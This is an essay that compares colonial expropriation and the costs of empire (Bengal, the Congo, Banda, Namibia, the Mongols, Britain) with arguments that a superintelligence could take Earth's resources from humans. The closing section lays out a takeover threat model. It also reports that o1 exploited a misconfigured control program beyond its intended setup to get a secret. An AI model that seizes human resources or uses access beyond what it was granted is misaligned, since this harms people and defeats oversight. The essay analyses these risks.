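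The harvest failed in 1769, and famine and disease followed in 1770. Warren Hastings, who took charge of Bengal in 1772, thought that at least a third of the inhabitants had died. Some modern historians think the toll was much lower. In *The Annals of Rural Bengal* (1868), the British official W. W. Hunter calculated that the government remitted less than 5% of the land tax during the famine and then added 10% for the following year. Hastings reported the net collections to London:

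| Revenue year | Million rupees |
|---|---|
| 1768–69 | 15.3 |
| 1769–70, when the harvest failed | 13.1 |
| 1770–71, when most of the deaths occurred | 14.0 |
| 1771–72 | 15.7 |

If a third of the people really had died, the tax on each survivor rose by about half. Hastings admitted that officials had kept the revenue up by violence. They also used a levy called *najai*, which made the remaining villagers pay the share of neighbours who had died or fled.

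Olson's far-sighted ruler would have cut taxes to keep his cultivators alive. But the officials in Bengal often hoped to make a fortune and go home within a few years, and the Company had promised the British government £400,000 a year out of its new wealth. Heavy taxes also take time to reduce output, because a peasant who has already sown his field cannot respond to a higher tax by sowing less. In the formula, revenue falls as soon as the rate passes one half, but collectors in Bengal could raise more money at first and leave their successors with the later loss.

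The loss had come by 1789, when the governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, described a third of the Company's territory as jungle inhabited only by wild beasts. Hunter found that landlords had begun to compete for tenants by offering lower rents. Scarcity made the surviving cultivators more valuable, and being able to move between landlords let them benefit.

### Rubber quotas in the Congo

From 1885 to 1908 the Congo Free State, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, was the personal colony of King Leopold II of Belgium. Edmund Dene Morel was a clerk at Elder Dempster, the Liverpool shipping line that carried the colony's trade. His job took him to the docks at Antwerp, where he learned how the colony worked without visiting it. Adam Hochschild retells the story in *King Leopold's Ghost* (1998).

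Morel compared the published trade figures for the Congo with what he knew the ships carried. Ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory, worth far more than the state admitted, and went back with soldiers, rifles and ammunition. He estimated that about 80% of the goods entering the Congo had nothing to do with trade. If Africans had been selling the rubber freely, the ships would have carried cloth, tools or money to pay them, but the cargoes contained very little of any of these. The state did not pay them in coin either. Morel concluded that only forced labour on a large scale could explain the figures.

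A gap between exports and imports does not prove this by itself, because a colony may be repaying foreign investors, and Belgians had put money into a Congo railway. But a railway company also has to pay the people who supply its freight, and repaying investors would not explain the rifles. Verelst's figures for Bengal had the same gap, though Bengali weavers at least received money for their cloth. Roger Casement, a British consul, travelled up the Congo River in 1903 and collected testimony that confirmed Morel's inference.

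In *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (2021), the economists Lowes and Montero describe how two companies, Abir and Anversoise, obtained rubber in the Congo Free State. Demand for rubber had soared after the invention of the pneumatic tyre. In 1892 King Leopold II, who owned most of the shares in both companies, granted them two large areas in the north. The companies' agents counted the men in each village and set a quota of about 4 kilograms of dried rubber per man every two weeks, which they treated as a tax. In one district, the men spent about ten days in every fourteen in the forest to meet the quota.

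The agents' pay depended on how much rubber they delivered. The companies deliberately recruited armed sentries from elsewhere, who whipped, imprisoned or killed people who delivered too little rubber and held their families hostage. Soldiers had to hand in a human hand for every bullet they used, to prove that they had not wasted it. Agents also imprisoned chiefs who refused to cooperate, and in July 1902 they held 44 at a single post.

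Abir's contract ran for 30 years and Anversoise's for 50, which should have encouraged both companies to conserve the rubber. Both left in 1906, after 14 years, when their methods had become notorious in Europe and the region's rubber was nearly exhausted. Most of it came from a vine that collectors easily damaged. Suppose a vine yields 1 a year forever if a collector taps it carefully, or 10 at once if he cuts it down. At a discount rate of 5%, careful tapping is worth 20. If plantations elsewhere will make wild rubber worthless in ten years, careful tapping is worth only 7.7, and the owner gains more by cutting the vine down.

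Lowes and Montero point out that the Free State had a near monopoly of natural rubber but would soon face competition from such plantations. Its owner therefore had reason to collect rubber quickly, whatever the contract allowed. Agents had even more reason to do so because their bonuses depended on that year's rubber, and villagers whose wives were held hostage had no reason to preserve the vines.

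The companies used up people in much the same way. Men away in the forest could not tend their fields, sentries raided the livestock, and hunger left villagers more vulnerable to sleeping sickness. Historians have estimated that some 10 million people, about half the Congo's population, died between 1880 and 1920. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so the figure is very uncertain, and it covers far more than the two concessions. Survivors could not leave for a better master as easily as tenants in Bengal could, because the companies kept their own village censuses and held chiefs responsible for the quotas of anyone who left.

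Lowes and Montero measured the lasting damage by comparing villages on either side of the concession boundaries. Leopold's officials knew little about the interior, so they drew these boundaries along the edges of river basins. The villages on either side had similar land, climate and disease and, as far as the surviving evidence shows, similar societies. Any sharp difference between them today therefore probably comes from the concessions.

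In surveys from 2007 and 2014, people just inside the old concessions had about 1.4 fewer years of schooling than people just outside, in a region where the average was about five. They were also about 26% less wealthy, and women and children were shorter for their age. The results held when the comparison was made in many other ways, and the differences at the edges of most other river basins in the country were smaller. The comparison probably understates the harm, because the villages outside were also under Leopold's rule.

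The chiefs may be part of the explanation. The companies had replaced uncooperative chiefs with men who would enforce the quotas. Lowes and Montero interviewed 520 people in a town on the edge of the Anversoise area. They found that villages inside the area were 35 percentage points less likely to elect their chief than those outside, and that their chiefs did less to maintain roads and schools. People whose families came from these villages were more trusting and more willing to share money, perhaps because they had learned to rely on one another rather than on their chiefs.

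### The nutmeg islands

The rubber companies Abir and Anversoise had nobody but the local people to collect their rubber. The Dutch East India Company found that it could replace the nutmeg growers of the Banda Islands, in what is now eastern Indonesia, and did so in 1621.

The Banda Islands were then the world's only source of nutmeg and mace, two spices from the same fruit. The islanders, perhaps 15,000 people, had sold the spices for centuries to traders from Java, Makassar and elsewhere. From 1602 the Dutch persuaded some of the leading men to sign contracts promising to sell to nobody else. The Bandanese did not keep these contracts, and could hardly have done so, because they relied on other traders for much of their rice and cloth and the Dutch did not bring enough of either. English merchants also offered better prices.

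Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the company's governor-general, arrived in 1621 with a fleet and about 2,000 men. His soldiers conquered the main island, burned villages and executed more than forty leaders. Thousands of people died in the fighting or of hunger in the hills. Others escaped by boat, and Coen shipped almost 800 to Batavia, now Jakarta. Perhaps a thousand Bandanese remained in the islands.

Coen then divided the groves into 68 plots and leased them to Dutch planters, who worked them with enslaved people from other parts of Asia. The planters had to sell the whole crop to the company at a fixed price. Some of the surviving Bandanese taught the newcomers how to tend the trees and dry the spice. On Hudson Bay, hunters' skill had protected them because Europeans could not easily acquire it, but a few captives could teach the skills needed to grow nutmeg.

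Replacing the Bandanese growers gave the company a monopoly on nutmeg as well as the crop itself. If the company had ruled and taxed them instead, growers with boats and other customers could have hidden part of the harvest from the tax collector, and every sack that reached the English would have lowered the price in Europe. The islands were also small enough for one fleet to overpower, which made the growers easier to remove.

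By the company's standard, the gamble probably succeeded. The company controlled the world's nutmeg for most of the next two centuries, though its planters had to keep buying slaves because so many of the slaves died. The directors in Amsterdam criticised Coen's harshness but rewarded him with 3,000 guilders. Banda shows that valuable trade does not always protect the people who supply it. Rival buyers offered the Bandanese better prices, which gave the Dutch another reason to get rid of the islanders.

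### Leutwein and Trotha

Theodor Leutwein, the governor of German South West Africa (now Namibia), argued openly that his colonial subjects were too useful to kill. By 1904 he had spent ten years extending German control over the Herero, a cattle-herding people, by allying with some chiefs and acquiring land little by little. The Germans had been taking the Herero's land and cattle and mistreating them, and in January 1904 the Herero rose up and killed more than a hundred settlers and soldiers.

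Some Germans called for the destruction of the whole Herero people. Leutwein wrote to Berlin in February that this would be a serious economic mistake, because the colony needed them as cattle breeders and above all as labourers. He thought it would be enough to make them "politically dead". He also doubted that a people of 60,000 or 70,000 could easily be destroyed.

Berlin gave the military command to General Lothar von Trotha, who answered to the Kaiser and the general staff, not to Leutwein. After defeating the Herero at the Waterberg in August, Trotha's troops drove them into the Omaheke desert and kept them from the waterholes. On 2 October he ordered his men to shoot every Herero man found within the German border and to drive the women and children back into the desert. He wrote to Leutwein that he would destroy the rebellious tribes with rivers of blood and rivers of money.

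Trotha knew the economic argument and rejected it. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this kind of difficulty for Olson's theory in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006). He objected that Olson treats rulers much like profit-maximisers, and mentioned Stalin and Mao as real stationary bandits. Olson had allowed that autocrats crave military power and prestige, but he assumed these cravings would make them want more revenue, whereas Trotha was spending revenue to destroy the people who could have produced it.

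In December the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, persuaded the Kaiser to cancel the order, partly because the colony would need African workers. The army then put the surviving Herero, and later the Nama people of the south, in camps and made them work on railways and harbours. By the army's figures, about 45% of its prisoners died there. In 1911 the authorities counted some 15,000 Herero.

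The war cost Germany nearly 600 million marks, and afterwards farmers complained that they could not find enough labourers. Leutwein had been right about the economics, but the Herero's usefulness had protected them only when somebody who valued their labour was in charge. The colony could also have a workforce without keeping every Herero alive. Even under Leutwein, being useful offered them little, because he wanted workers and had no use for independent owners of land and cattle. In 1907 the colony forbade Africans to own either without the governor's permission, and required them to carry passes that tied them to an employer.

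### How rare was total expropriation?

In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi claims that technologically advanced conquerors rarely killed a whole people or took all their property, and he gives several examples of people who kept much of theirs.

Some members of the Aztec royal family became part of the Spanish nobility. In 1526 Hernán Cortés granted Isabel Moctezuma, the emperor's daughter, the town of Tacuba and its tribute, and other descendants later held Spanish titles. But Cortés had tortured Cuauhtémoc, the last Aztec ruler, to find gold, and hanged him in 1525. According to Assadi, the royals survived because they made the country easier to run. Isabel could live well because commoners in Tacuba now delivered their tribute to her under Spanish law.

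Tlaxcala, a city-state that also kept some of its lands, had supplied Cortés with thousands of soldiers against the Aztecs. Spain was rewarding an ally it still needed, but the Crown later collected maize from the Tlaxcalans every year.

Assadi's Indian example is the royal house of Hyderabad, which kept its lands and titles until the new Indian state annexed Hyderabad in 1948. Princes like these governed about two-fifths of the subcontinent under British supervision, but had lost control of foreign policy. In 1853 the British made Hyderabad hand over the revenue of its cotton province, Berar, to pay for troops under British command. Britain annexed several other princely states between 1848 and 1856, but stopped after the rebellion of 1857, having found that friendly princes could help keep the rest of India quiet.

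These examples support Assadi's claim, since large conquered populations usually stayed where they were and their rulers often kept some property. But most of the examples are royals and allies, who kept their property in return for helping to govern everyone else. The companies in the Congo also used chiefs to help them govern, and imprisoned those who refused. "Not total" is also a low standard, because it covers even Bengal in 1770 and the Free State under Leopold, where most people kept their villages but very many of them died.

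Assadi grants that partial expropriation can be rational, and explains Tasmania partly by the gap in technology. Banda is harder to explain this way, because the Bandanese were experienced merchants who traded across the region, and the Dutch destroyed them for a commercial reason that seems to have been sound.

Assadi's most striking example comes from the Mongol conquest of north China. The Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture, until Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax it instead. This fits the replacement condition almost exactly, with the emptied land as $N$ and the tax as $R$. The story does not appear in *The Secret History of the Mongols*, the chronicle to which Assadi attributes it. Yelü, whom Assadi calls a Mongol nobleman, was a Khitan, from a people who had once ruled north China.

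*Yelü Chucai's Movement in the Mongolian Court Described in Yuanshi* (Sletneva, 2022) describes how Yelü argued for taxing the people of north China. After Ögedei became khan in 1229, his treasury was receiving nothing from the region because Mongol commanders kept what they plundered. Some generals and courtiers wanted to destroy the conquered population and graze animals on the land. Yelü promised the khan a yearly revenue of 500,000 ounces of silver, 80,000 pieces of silk and more than 400,000 measures of grain if he left the people in place and let civil officials tax them, and Ögedei agreed to try it.

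Sletneva takes these figures from an inscription by Song Zizhen, an official of the time, and warns that Chinese writers tended to embellish their accounts of the khans' advisers. Song had a personal reason to do so, since according to the historian Igor de Rachewiltz he was Yelü's close friend and wrote the inscription in 1267 at the request of Yelü's son. De Rachewiltz also knew of no Persian or Arabic source that mentions Yelü. The generals may have been less serious about their plan, or further from getting their way, than Yelü's admirers believed.

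Rachewiltz himself accepts that Yelü saved north China from becoming a grazing ground. He thinks Yelü appealed to the conquerors' "cupidity" because he knew no other argument would work. The Mongols had lived from herds and plunder and had little idea how much tax a farming population could pay. If the story is true, the two sides at court disagreed about the size of $R$, and millions of lives depended on whether Yelü could convince the khan that it was larger than $N$. According to the encyclopedia entry *Yeh-lü Ch'u-ts'ai*, the first collections in one district in 1231 matched his forecast, and the delighted khan made him head of the secretariat.

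By then the wars had emptied much of the country. The previous dynasty had counted more than 7 million households there in 1207, but the Mongols counted fewer than 2 million in their census of the mid-1230s. Many of the missing had fled or avoided the count. Yelü also soon lost the khan's confidence. In 1239 a Central Asian merchant named Abd al-Rahman offered 2.2 million ounces of silver for the right to collect the taxes, twice the existing quota. Ögedei accepted the offer despite Yelü's protest that it would ruin the people.

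## Who paid for conquest and who gained

Critics of empire have long argued that European countries spent more on their colonies than they got back. *Do empires make economic sense?*, a recent essay from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, describes most imperial projects as probable loss-makers. If that is right, a country that understood its own interest would have kept to trade. But the same conquest could affect treasuries, taxpayers, chartered companies, investors, settlers and colonised peoples differently.

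### Smith and Bentham against colonies

In Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), the Scottish economist Adam Smith compared the American colonies to a large estate that England had acquired for some of its subjects. British merchants had contributed nothing to the purchase, but they persuaded Parliament to make the colonists buy their European goods only from Britain and send it the crops the merchants wanted. Smith thought Britain ruled the colonies for the sake of this monopoly and got nothing else from them.

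The monopoly was expensive to keep. In peacetime Britain paid for twenty regiments in the colonies and a naval force to stop foreign smugglers. The Seven Years' War of 1756 to 1763 cost more than £90 million, about eight times the government's yearly revenue when Smith was writing. Smith counted all of it as a cost of the colonies, including the fighting in Germany and India.

Smith thought the monopoly itself was also harmful, because it raised profits in colonial trade and so drew capital away from business nearer home. If a merchant's money took three years to come back from Virginia but only one year from France, then in three years the same capital could buy British goods once for the Virginia trade or three times for the French. Merchants gained from the higher profits while most other people lost, and Smith concluded that Britain "derives nothing but loss from the dominion which she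 assumes over her colonies".

Adam Smith would have preferred Britain to give up its colonies and sign a free trade treaty with them, but he did not expect any government to do so. Giving up a province wounds a nation's pride, he argued, and deprives the people who govern of profitable offices and the chance of a fortune, however little everyone else gets from the province.

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the French National Convention similar advice in *Emancipate Your Colonies* in 1793. He argued that a country's trade depends on how much capital it has, so merchants who lose a colony can invest the same money elsewhere. In the late 1830s an opponent of British policy reissued the pamphlet with a dedication warning the prime minister, Lord Melbourne, against fighting to keep Canada.

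Most of Smith's £90 million, however, went on fighting other Europeans. Land in Britain usually sold for thirty times its yearly rent, but England had acquired its American land for little more than the cost of the voyages that explored the coast and took "fictitious possession" of it, as Smith put it. He also thought that settlers on thinly populated land grew rich faster than any other society. His argument therefore counts against holding colonies for a trade monopoly, but not against taking land. He recognised that conquest had been a disaster for the native inhabitants, but he did not count their losses here.

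### Measuring the return on empire

Davis and Huttenback (1982) began using company records to test such claims in *The Political Economy of British Imperialism*. Their book *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986) compares the profits of 482 British-owned firms at home, in the empire and in foreign countries from 1860 to 1912. Balachandran (1990) reviews the results in *Imperialism*. In most industries, the imperial firms were the most profitable until the early 1880s. They then did worse than domestic and foreign firms until the early 1900s, and slightly better than domestic firms in the last decade of the period. Britain therefore joined in the conquest of Africa mostly when imperial firms were, on average, a poor investment.

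Defence was the largest cost, at just over £1 a year for each British resident, more than in France, Germany, the United States or about a dozen other developed countries. If Britain had spent as much per head as France and Germany did, each resident would have saved £0.63 a year. Daunton (2023) reports in *Who Benefited from the British Empire?* that this could have cut taxes by 12%. Davis and Huttenback put the whole cost of the empire at £0.95 a head, after adding subsidies, higher borrowing costs for the British government and official agents' help to colonies in buying goods and raising loans.

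They also used the share registers of 260 firms to find out who had invested. Londoners made up 58.5% of the shareholders in imperial firms but only 20.8% in domestic ones, and peers and gentlemen particularly favoured imperial shares. The middle classes paid more towards the empire in taxes than they got back, while the elite got back more than they paid. The journalist John Hobson made much the same complaint in 1902, writing that imperialism cost the taxpayer dearly and enriched investors, officials and arms suppliers.

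Ownership may have been less concentrated than it appears from the registers. Daunton points out that most overseas investment was in government and railway securities, which many more people held than held company shares. Industrial families in Dundee, for example, bought American railway securities and Australian government bonds.

In *The costs and benefits of British imperialism 1846–1914*, O'Brien (1988) agreed that the burden was heavy and unequally shared, and argued that Britain's economy could have grown without the empire. According to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Imperialism is not the foundation of economic growth*, he estimated that taxes could have been almost a quarter lower without the empire, about twice the cut that Davis and Huttenback proposed.

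Estimates of what Britain gained are just as uncertain. Michael Edelstein estimated that if Britain had lost political control of its colonies, its national income would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.3% in 1870 and 4.9 to 6.5% in 1913 (discussed in O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura, 1998, *Balance Sheets for the Acquisition, Retention and Loss of European Empires Overseas*). But he assumed that the workers and capital producing goods for the colonies would otherwise have been idle. Spanish exporters recovered quickly after Spain lost Cuba, Puerto Rico and the Philippines in 1898, and British firms would probably have found other customers too. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura think the gain from imperial trade may have been as low as 2%.

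Average income in Britain was around £40 a year in this period, so Davis and Huttenback's £0.95 a head was a little over 2% of it. On the sceptics' own figures, the gain from trade and the cost of empire roughly cancel out. Whether Britain as a whole gained or lost depends on how large a navy it would have kept without an empire.

### The navy Britain would have needed anyway

In *The British Empire, 1870-1914*, Offer (1993) criticised Davis and Huttenback's treatment of both returns and defence costs. They had worked out returns from company accounts, where the rate of profit depends on how accountants value a firm's capital and may differ from what shareholders earned. Offer also found that British defence costs compared well with those of France and Germany.

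Conscription is one reason Britain's army looks expensive beside those of France and Germany. If an army conscripts a man who would have earned 50 and pays him 10, the government records a cost of 10, but the country loses 50 of output. Britain recruited volunteers at closer to their full cost. But Daunton cites estimates that put Britain's defence costs at about the German level and a third below the French.

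Offer also argued that Britain, as an island that imported much of its food, would have needed a strong navy with or without colonies. He thought the colonies' small contributions were to be expected in an alliance, where the member with the most to lose pays the most because it would have to defend itself anyway. Davis and Huttenback's study ends in 1912, just before the empire became most useful. In the First World War the white dominions supplied 1.2 million men, and Canada made between a quarter and a third of Britain's shells in 1917.

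The historian Paul Kennedy replied to O'Brien in 1989 that his account neglected what British power did for security and trade. Defenders of empire often add that free trade around the world depended on that power, so some of the gains from all of Britain's trade should be counted among the benefits of empire. Balachandran notes that O'Brien, in answering Kennedy, had to assume that India would have become just as united and economically integrated without British rule. Balachandran also doubts that a Victorian minister could have known that France and Germany would leave Britain's former colonies alone.

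These replies greatly weaken the case that empire wasted money. But O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura think Britain's attention to its empire also kept it from building the alliances and the army that might have deterred Germany. If they are right, the colonies helped Britain win a war that it might have avoided if it had held fewer colonies.

### The drain from India

British taxpayers paid little to rule India because Indian taxpayers bore the cost. Daunton notes that India paid for the British troops stationed there and for Indian troops that Britain sent to fight elsewhere, including 11,000 in China in 1860 and 12,000 in Ethiopia in 1867–68.

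Dadabhai Naoroji, who became the first Indian member of the House of Commons in 1892, called the flow of money from India to Britain a drain and estimated it at £30 million a year. He counted the salaries and pensions that India paid in Britain, the savings that British officials sent home, the interest on loans and the cost of running India's government from London. He did not ask for independence. He compared the drain with what would have happened if the British government had kept its promise to employ Indians, who would have spent their salaries in India.

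Other estimates are far larger or far smaller. The economist Utsa Patnaik put the drain from 1765 to 1938 at about $45 trillion. She counted India's whole export surplus as drain and added 5% interest up to the present, which assumes that Indians would otherwise have kept all these earnings and invested them at that rate. The interest makes up most of the total. £1 that left India in 1800 would have grown to about £17,000 by 2000 at 5%, but to only £370 at 3%. Angus Maddison, who also used the export surplus but added no interest, put the drain at around 1% of India's national income a year between the 1860s and the 1930s.

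Historians such as Tirthankar Roy regard much of the money that left India as payment for capital and skills the country needed. They assume that an independent India would have had to buy many of the same services abroad.

This choice matters a great deal for a railway loan. Suppose India borrows 100 in London at 4%, so that 4 a year leaves the country as interest.

| What India would have done without British rule | Effect of British rule on India |
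|---|---|
| Borrowed from Indian savers at 4% | 4 a year leaves the country |
| Borrowed abroad at 4% | No difference |
| Borrowed abroad at 6%, without a British guarantee | India saves 2 a year |

Davis and Huttenback estimated that cheaper borrowing of this kind saved the dependent colonies about 5% of their tax bills. But a guarantee is worth less if the borrower cannot decide how to spend the loan. The India Office in London favoured British firms for railway contracts even when they were not the most competitive. Indian taxpayers also had no say over the wars and salaries they paid for. Given the choice, they might have refused even real services or bought them more cheaply.

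Daunton accepts that there was a drain in Naoroji's time but calls it a mistake to claim one for the eighteenth century, when Britain was sending silver to India to pay for textiles. This argument holds for the years before the East India Company began buying Bengali cloth with Bengal's tax revenue, but not for the decades after.

Balachandran treats whether Britain gained and whether the colonies lost as separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. Even if wealth drained from India, Britain may not have made a profit. Both sides can lose if soldiers and officials use up more than the conqueror collects.

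### When the people who gain do not pay

Suppose a conquest costs a government 100, all paid by ordinary taxpayers. The people who owned the land lose 90, and the other parties gain or lose as follows.

| Party | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Taxpayers at home | −100 |
| Officials and army suppliers | +10 |
| Investors | +20 |
| Settlers | +60 |

The home country and its settlers together lose 10, so a government that cared equally about all of them would not conquer the land. The settlers would not pay 100 for the conquest either. But officials, suppliers, investors and settlers want the conquest, and they get it if they have more influence than the taxpayers.

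Usually the people who gain pay some of the taxes too. If a group gains $G$ from a conquest that costs $F$, and pays a share $s$ of that cost, the group does well out of it when

$$G > sF$$

The country gains only if everyone's combined gains exceed $F$. Georgia's planters could therefore profit from the removal of the Cherokees even if the country lost money. The argument that a standing army made settlers more willing to fight rests on the same reasoning.

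The split also affects the choice between war and purchase. A country that pays for both prefers war only when $F$ is less than the price, $P$. But settlers who pay the full price of land and only a share $s$ of the cost of war prefer war whenever $sF < P$. If land would cost 50 to buy and 200 to conquer, settlers who pay a tenth of the cost of war prefer it, because it costs them only 20. This bias disappears when the treasury also pays for land, as the United States did when it bought land by treaty, but settlers still have reason to demand more land.

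Chartered companies divided the gains and costs in other ways. The East India Company's officials made fortunes in Bengal, but by 1773 the Company was so short of money that it borrowed £1.4 million from the British government. The Royal Niger Company's shareholders did better, because the government paid the company £865,000 in compensation when it gave up its territory in 1900.

Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company conquered what is now Zimbabwe in the 1890s and governed it until 1923 without paying its shareholders a dividend. White settlers made up only about one in twenty of the colony's people, but a 1930 law reserved about half of the land for them, and the Africans who had lived there lost it. The company's accounts do not record this transfer, so the conquest would look like a failure if judged by them alone.

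British manufacturers could gain from empire too, even though they paid taxes for it. In 1859 the government of India put a duty on imported cloth to help pay for suppressing the rebellion of 1857. Lancashire had many swing votes, and its cotton industry got the duty reduced in 1862 and abolished in 1882. When the government restored the duty in 1894, it also taxed Indian cloth to satisfy Lancashire. Daunton uses this history to question Hobson's picture of an empire run for rich investors in the south of England.

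Even if conquest caused a large national loss, the people who decided on it might not have done better by trading. Smith expected free trade with independent colonies to be better for most British people but worse for the merchants. An official whose career depended on governing a province would have gained little from a trade treaty with it.

### Settler land in the accounts

Averages over a whole empire can hide very large gains in some places. Davis and Huttenback found that the self-governing colonies, where most of the settlers lived, benefited more than India or the other dependencies. Cheaper loans saved the self-governing colonies about 10% of their tax bills, and because Britain paid for most of their defence, they could spend more on public works and schools.

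These are gains from staying in the empire, and they do not count the land itself. To ask what Britain would have lost without political control of its colonies, Edelstein imagined an independent Australia or Canada in which the settlers still owned their farms. Davis and Huttenback began their account in 1860, when settlers already occupied much of eastern Canada and south-eastern Australia. Such studies measure the value of continuing to rule the settlers, so they cannot show whether taking the land cost more than it returned.

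Starting the count later also leaves out costs. O'Brien and Prados de la Escosura point out that governments tended to treat past spending on conquest as finished, although interest on Britain's national debt still took 56% of its tax revenue in the 1820s. Much of that debt, however, came from wars against France and other European powers, which had usually cost far more than fighting the Indigenous owners of the land.

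The land went on producing for the settlers and their descendants. By Maddison's estimates, average incomes in the United States, Australia and New Zealand were higher than in Britain by 1913. The settlers' own work, skills and borrowed capital explain part of this wealth, but they also had plenty of good land per person, most of which they had got for far less than it was worth. Britain could reasonably count its thirteen American colonies as a bad investment after losing them in 1783, but the settlers there kept the land.

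## The argument applied to AI: land, sunlight and human bodies

Settlers kept gaining from the land they took long after the fighting ended, and Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could gain from the whole Earth in the same way. In the essay with the hot dog example, he compares humans who hope to trade with a superintelligence to Native Americans, whose land could be worth more to Europeans than anything they could sell. The argument has four premises.

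1. Humans occupy land, sunlight and other matter that a superintelligence could use.
2. It would get more by using these things itself than by trading for what humans make with them.
3. The difference would be larger than the cost of taking them.
4. It would have no other reason to leave them to us.

A conqueror choosing between taxing people and removing them faced much the same choice, and gained by removal when $N - R > rC$. Here $N$ is what the Earth's resources would yield the AI each year, $R$ is its yearly gain from trading with the humans who hold them, $C$ is the one-off cost of taking them and $r$ is the discount rate. If $S$ is the yearly value it places on sparing us for any other reason, it gains by taking when

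$$N - R - S > rC$$

### A small share of the Sun

Yudkowsky argues that the size of the solar system does not mean superintelligences will leave the Earth alone. He is responding to a claim sometimes made by people who want AI development to speed up. He agrees that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the light by leaving a gap for the Earth. But Bernard Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it, even though $77 is the same share of his $170 billion fortune.

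The inequality does not include the AI's total wealth. If the light is worth more than what the AI gives up by closing the gap, the AI gains by closing it, however much light it already has. The gap is also small only compared with the Sun. The Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, nearly 9,000 times the power that humanity gets from all its fuels and power stations.

An AI that already had most of what it wanted might value the extra light very little. Yudkowsky doubts that such easygoing AIs will save us, because companies are trying to build the opposite. He writes that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Even if many superintelligences had modest wants, a single ambitious one could use up the light.

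He supports this with a hacking exercise that OpenAI gave its model o1 in 2024. The server that o1 was meant to break into had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a misconfigured control program, and used it to start a new copy of the server that printed the secret text o1 was looking for. This is good evidence that training on hard problems makes a model persistent, but weaker evidence that a model will want unlimited resources, since o1 was still doing a task OpenAI had set.

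Human bodies would be worth much less to an AI than sunlight. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, repeats Yudkowsky's warning that an AI may neither love nor hate you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." A body stores roughly 500 million joules of energy, so all 8 billion of us together hold about as much as the Earth receives from the Sun in 23 seconds. We also make up less than a trillionth of the Earth's mass. But even if an AI had no use for our bodies, Soares points out that everything living on the surface would freeze if it took the sunlight.

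Keeping people alive would take far less than all of this light. A human body uses about 100 watts, so humanity uses about 800 gigawatts, or one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Crops waste most of the light that falls on them, but if they turned 0.5% of it into food energy, feeding everyone would take about a thousandth of the Earth's sunlight. Yudkowsky concludes that the size of the solar system hardly matters, because an AI that wanted us to live could keep us alive with a fraction of the Earth's light, while one that didn't would have no reason to leave us even that, however much light it had elsewhere.

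### What humans could offer in return

Trade could still save us if we made better use of the Earth than an AI could. In *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, Stuart Armstrong explains why this is unlikely. Suppose you need 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If you exchange one video for two hamburgers, you save 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. But the AI could make 500 videos with the energy you spent on one, so it would gain 10,000 joules by taking that energy instead of trading.

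Real farmland wastes sunlight on a similar scale. If crops capture 0.5% of the light, feeding one person takes 20,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels converting a fifth of that light would supply 4,000 watts of electricity, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. An AI that could do a person's work on less than 4,000 watts would therefore get more work out of the field by covering it with panels than by growing food for people, if the panels and computers cost little enough.

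Scarce skills might raise the price of human work, but only up to the cost of the next best supplier. Yudkowsky compares trading with an AI to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77, which will not work if he can buy one for less elsewhere. An AI might even make its own supplier. In Soares's view, it would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into "an even better trading partner", or into a machine it did not have to pay. He thinks people keep cows partly because nobody yet knows how to turn the same matter into something more useful. The Dutch did something similar when they replaced the nutmeg growers of Banda with other human workers.

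### Wages and horses

People could lose their livelihoods in this way even if nobody used force. An Econlib essay describes a 2025 model by the economist Pascal Restrepo, in which wages move towards the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Like the ceiling on a Sylvanian's pay, this cost does not depend on what a worker needs to live on.

Yudkowsky's example of horses fits this pattern. The United States had more than 20 million horses in the 1910s and between 3 and 4.5 million around 1960. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith notes that horses took up city stables and their caretakers' time, both of which had become more valuable for other purposes. Feed was not the main problem, he writes, because food was becoming cheaper.

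The comparison with horses has limits, because people can vote and learn new trades. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascal Restrepo argued in 2018 that humans, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. This is a good reason to expect people to keep finding work as machines learn old tasks one by one. That advantage would not help much against a superintelligence, which would be better at the new tasks as soon as they appeared. Shares in AI companies could replace lost wages, but they would be no safer than the Sylvanian's title to her plot.

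### When humans and AIs need the same things

Noah Smith gives the strongest economic case that people could still earn a good living. In his example, a unit of computing power can provide a medical appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor provides one worth $200. But the same unit could do engineering worth $2,000. Using it for medicine would give up $1,000, so it makes sense to hire the human doctor. This remains true however good AI becomes, as long as computing power is limited and has more valuable uses elsewhere.

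The example works because the doctor uses no computing power, but she does use energy and land. Suppose the energy and land that support her for an hour could instead build and run a fifth of a unit. This would do $400 worth of engineering, twice the value of her appointment. Whoever owned the computers could then afford to outbid her for the food and housing she needs.

Noah Smith accepts this. His argument requires some limit on AI that does not apply to humans, and in a 2026 introduction to the essay he says his case amounts to support for some kind of limit on data centres. He cites late nineteenth-century India, where growing crops for distant buyers is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions. He hopes chips will stay so hard to make that energy is not the bottleneck, and notes that the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. If energy does become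 the bottleneck, he expects governments to tax AI owners or limit the resources AIs can use.

A reply to him, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, points out that this last defence relies on politics, because economics alone no longer guarantees people a living. Human workers would also waste some of the inputs they shared with AIs. Nobody would want a human surgeon, however cheap, if an AI had a higher success rate. In many jobs, an AI could finish the work before anyone had explained the task to a person.

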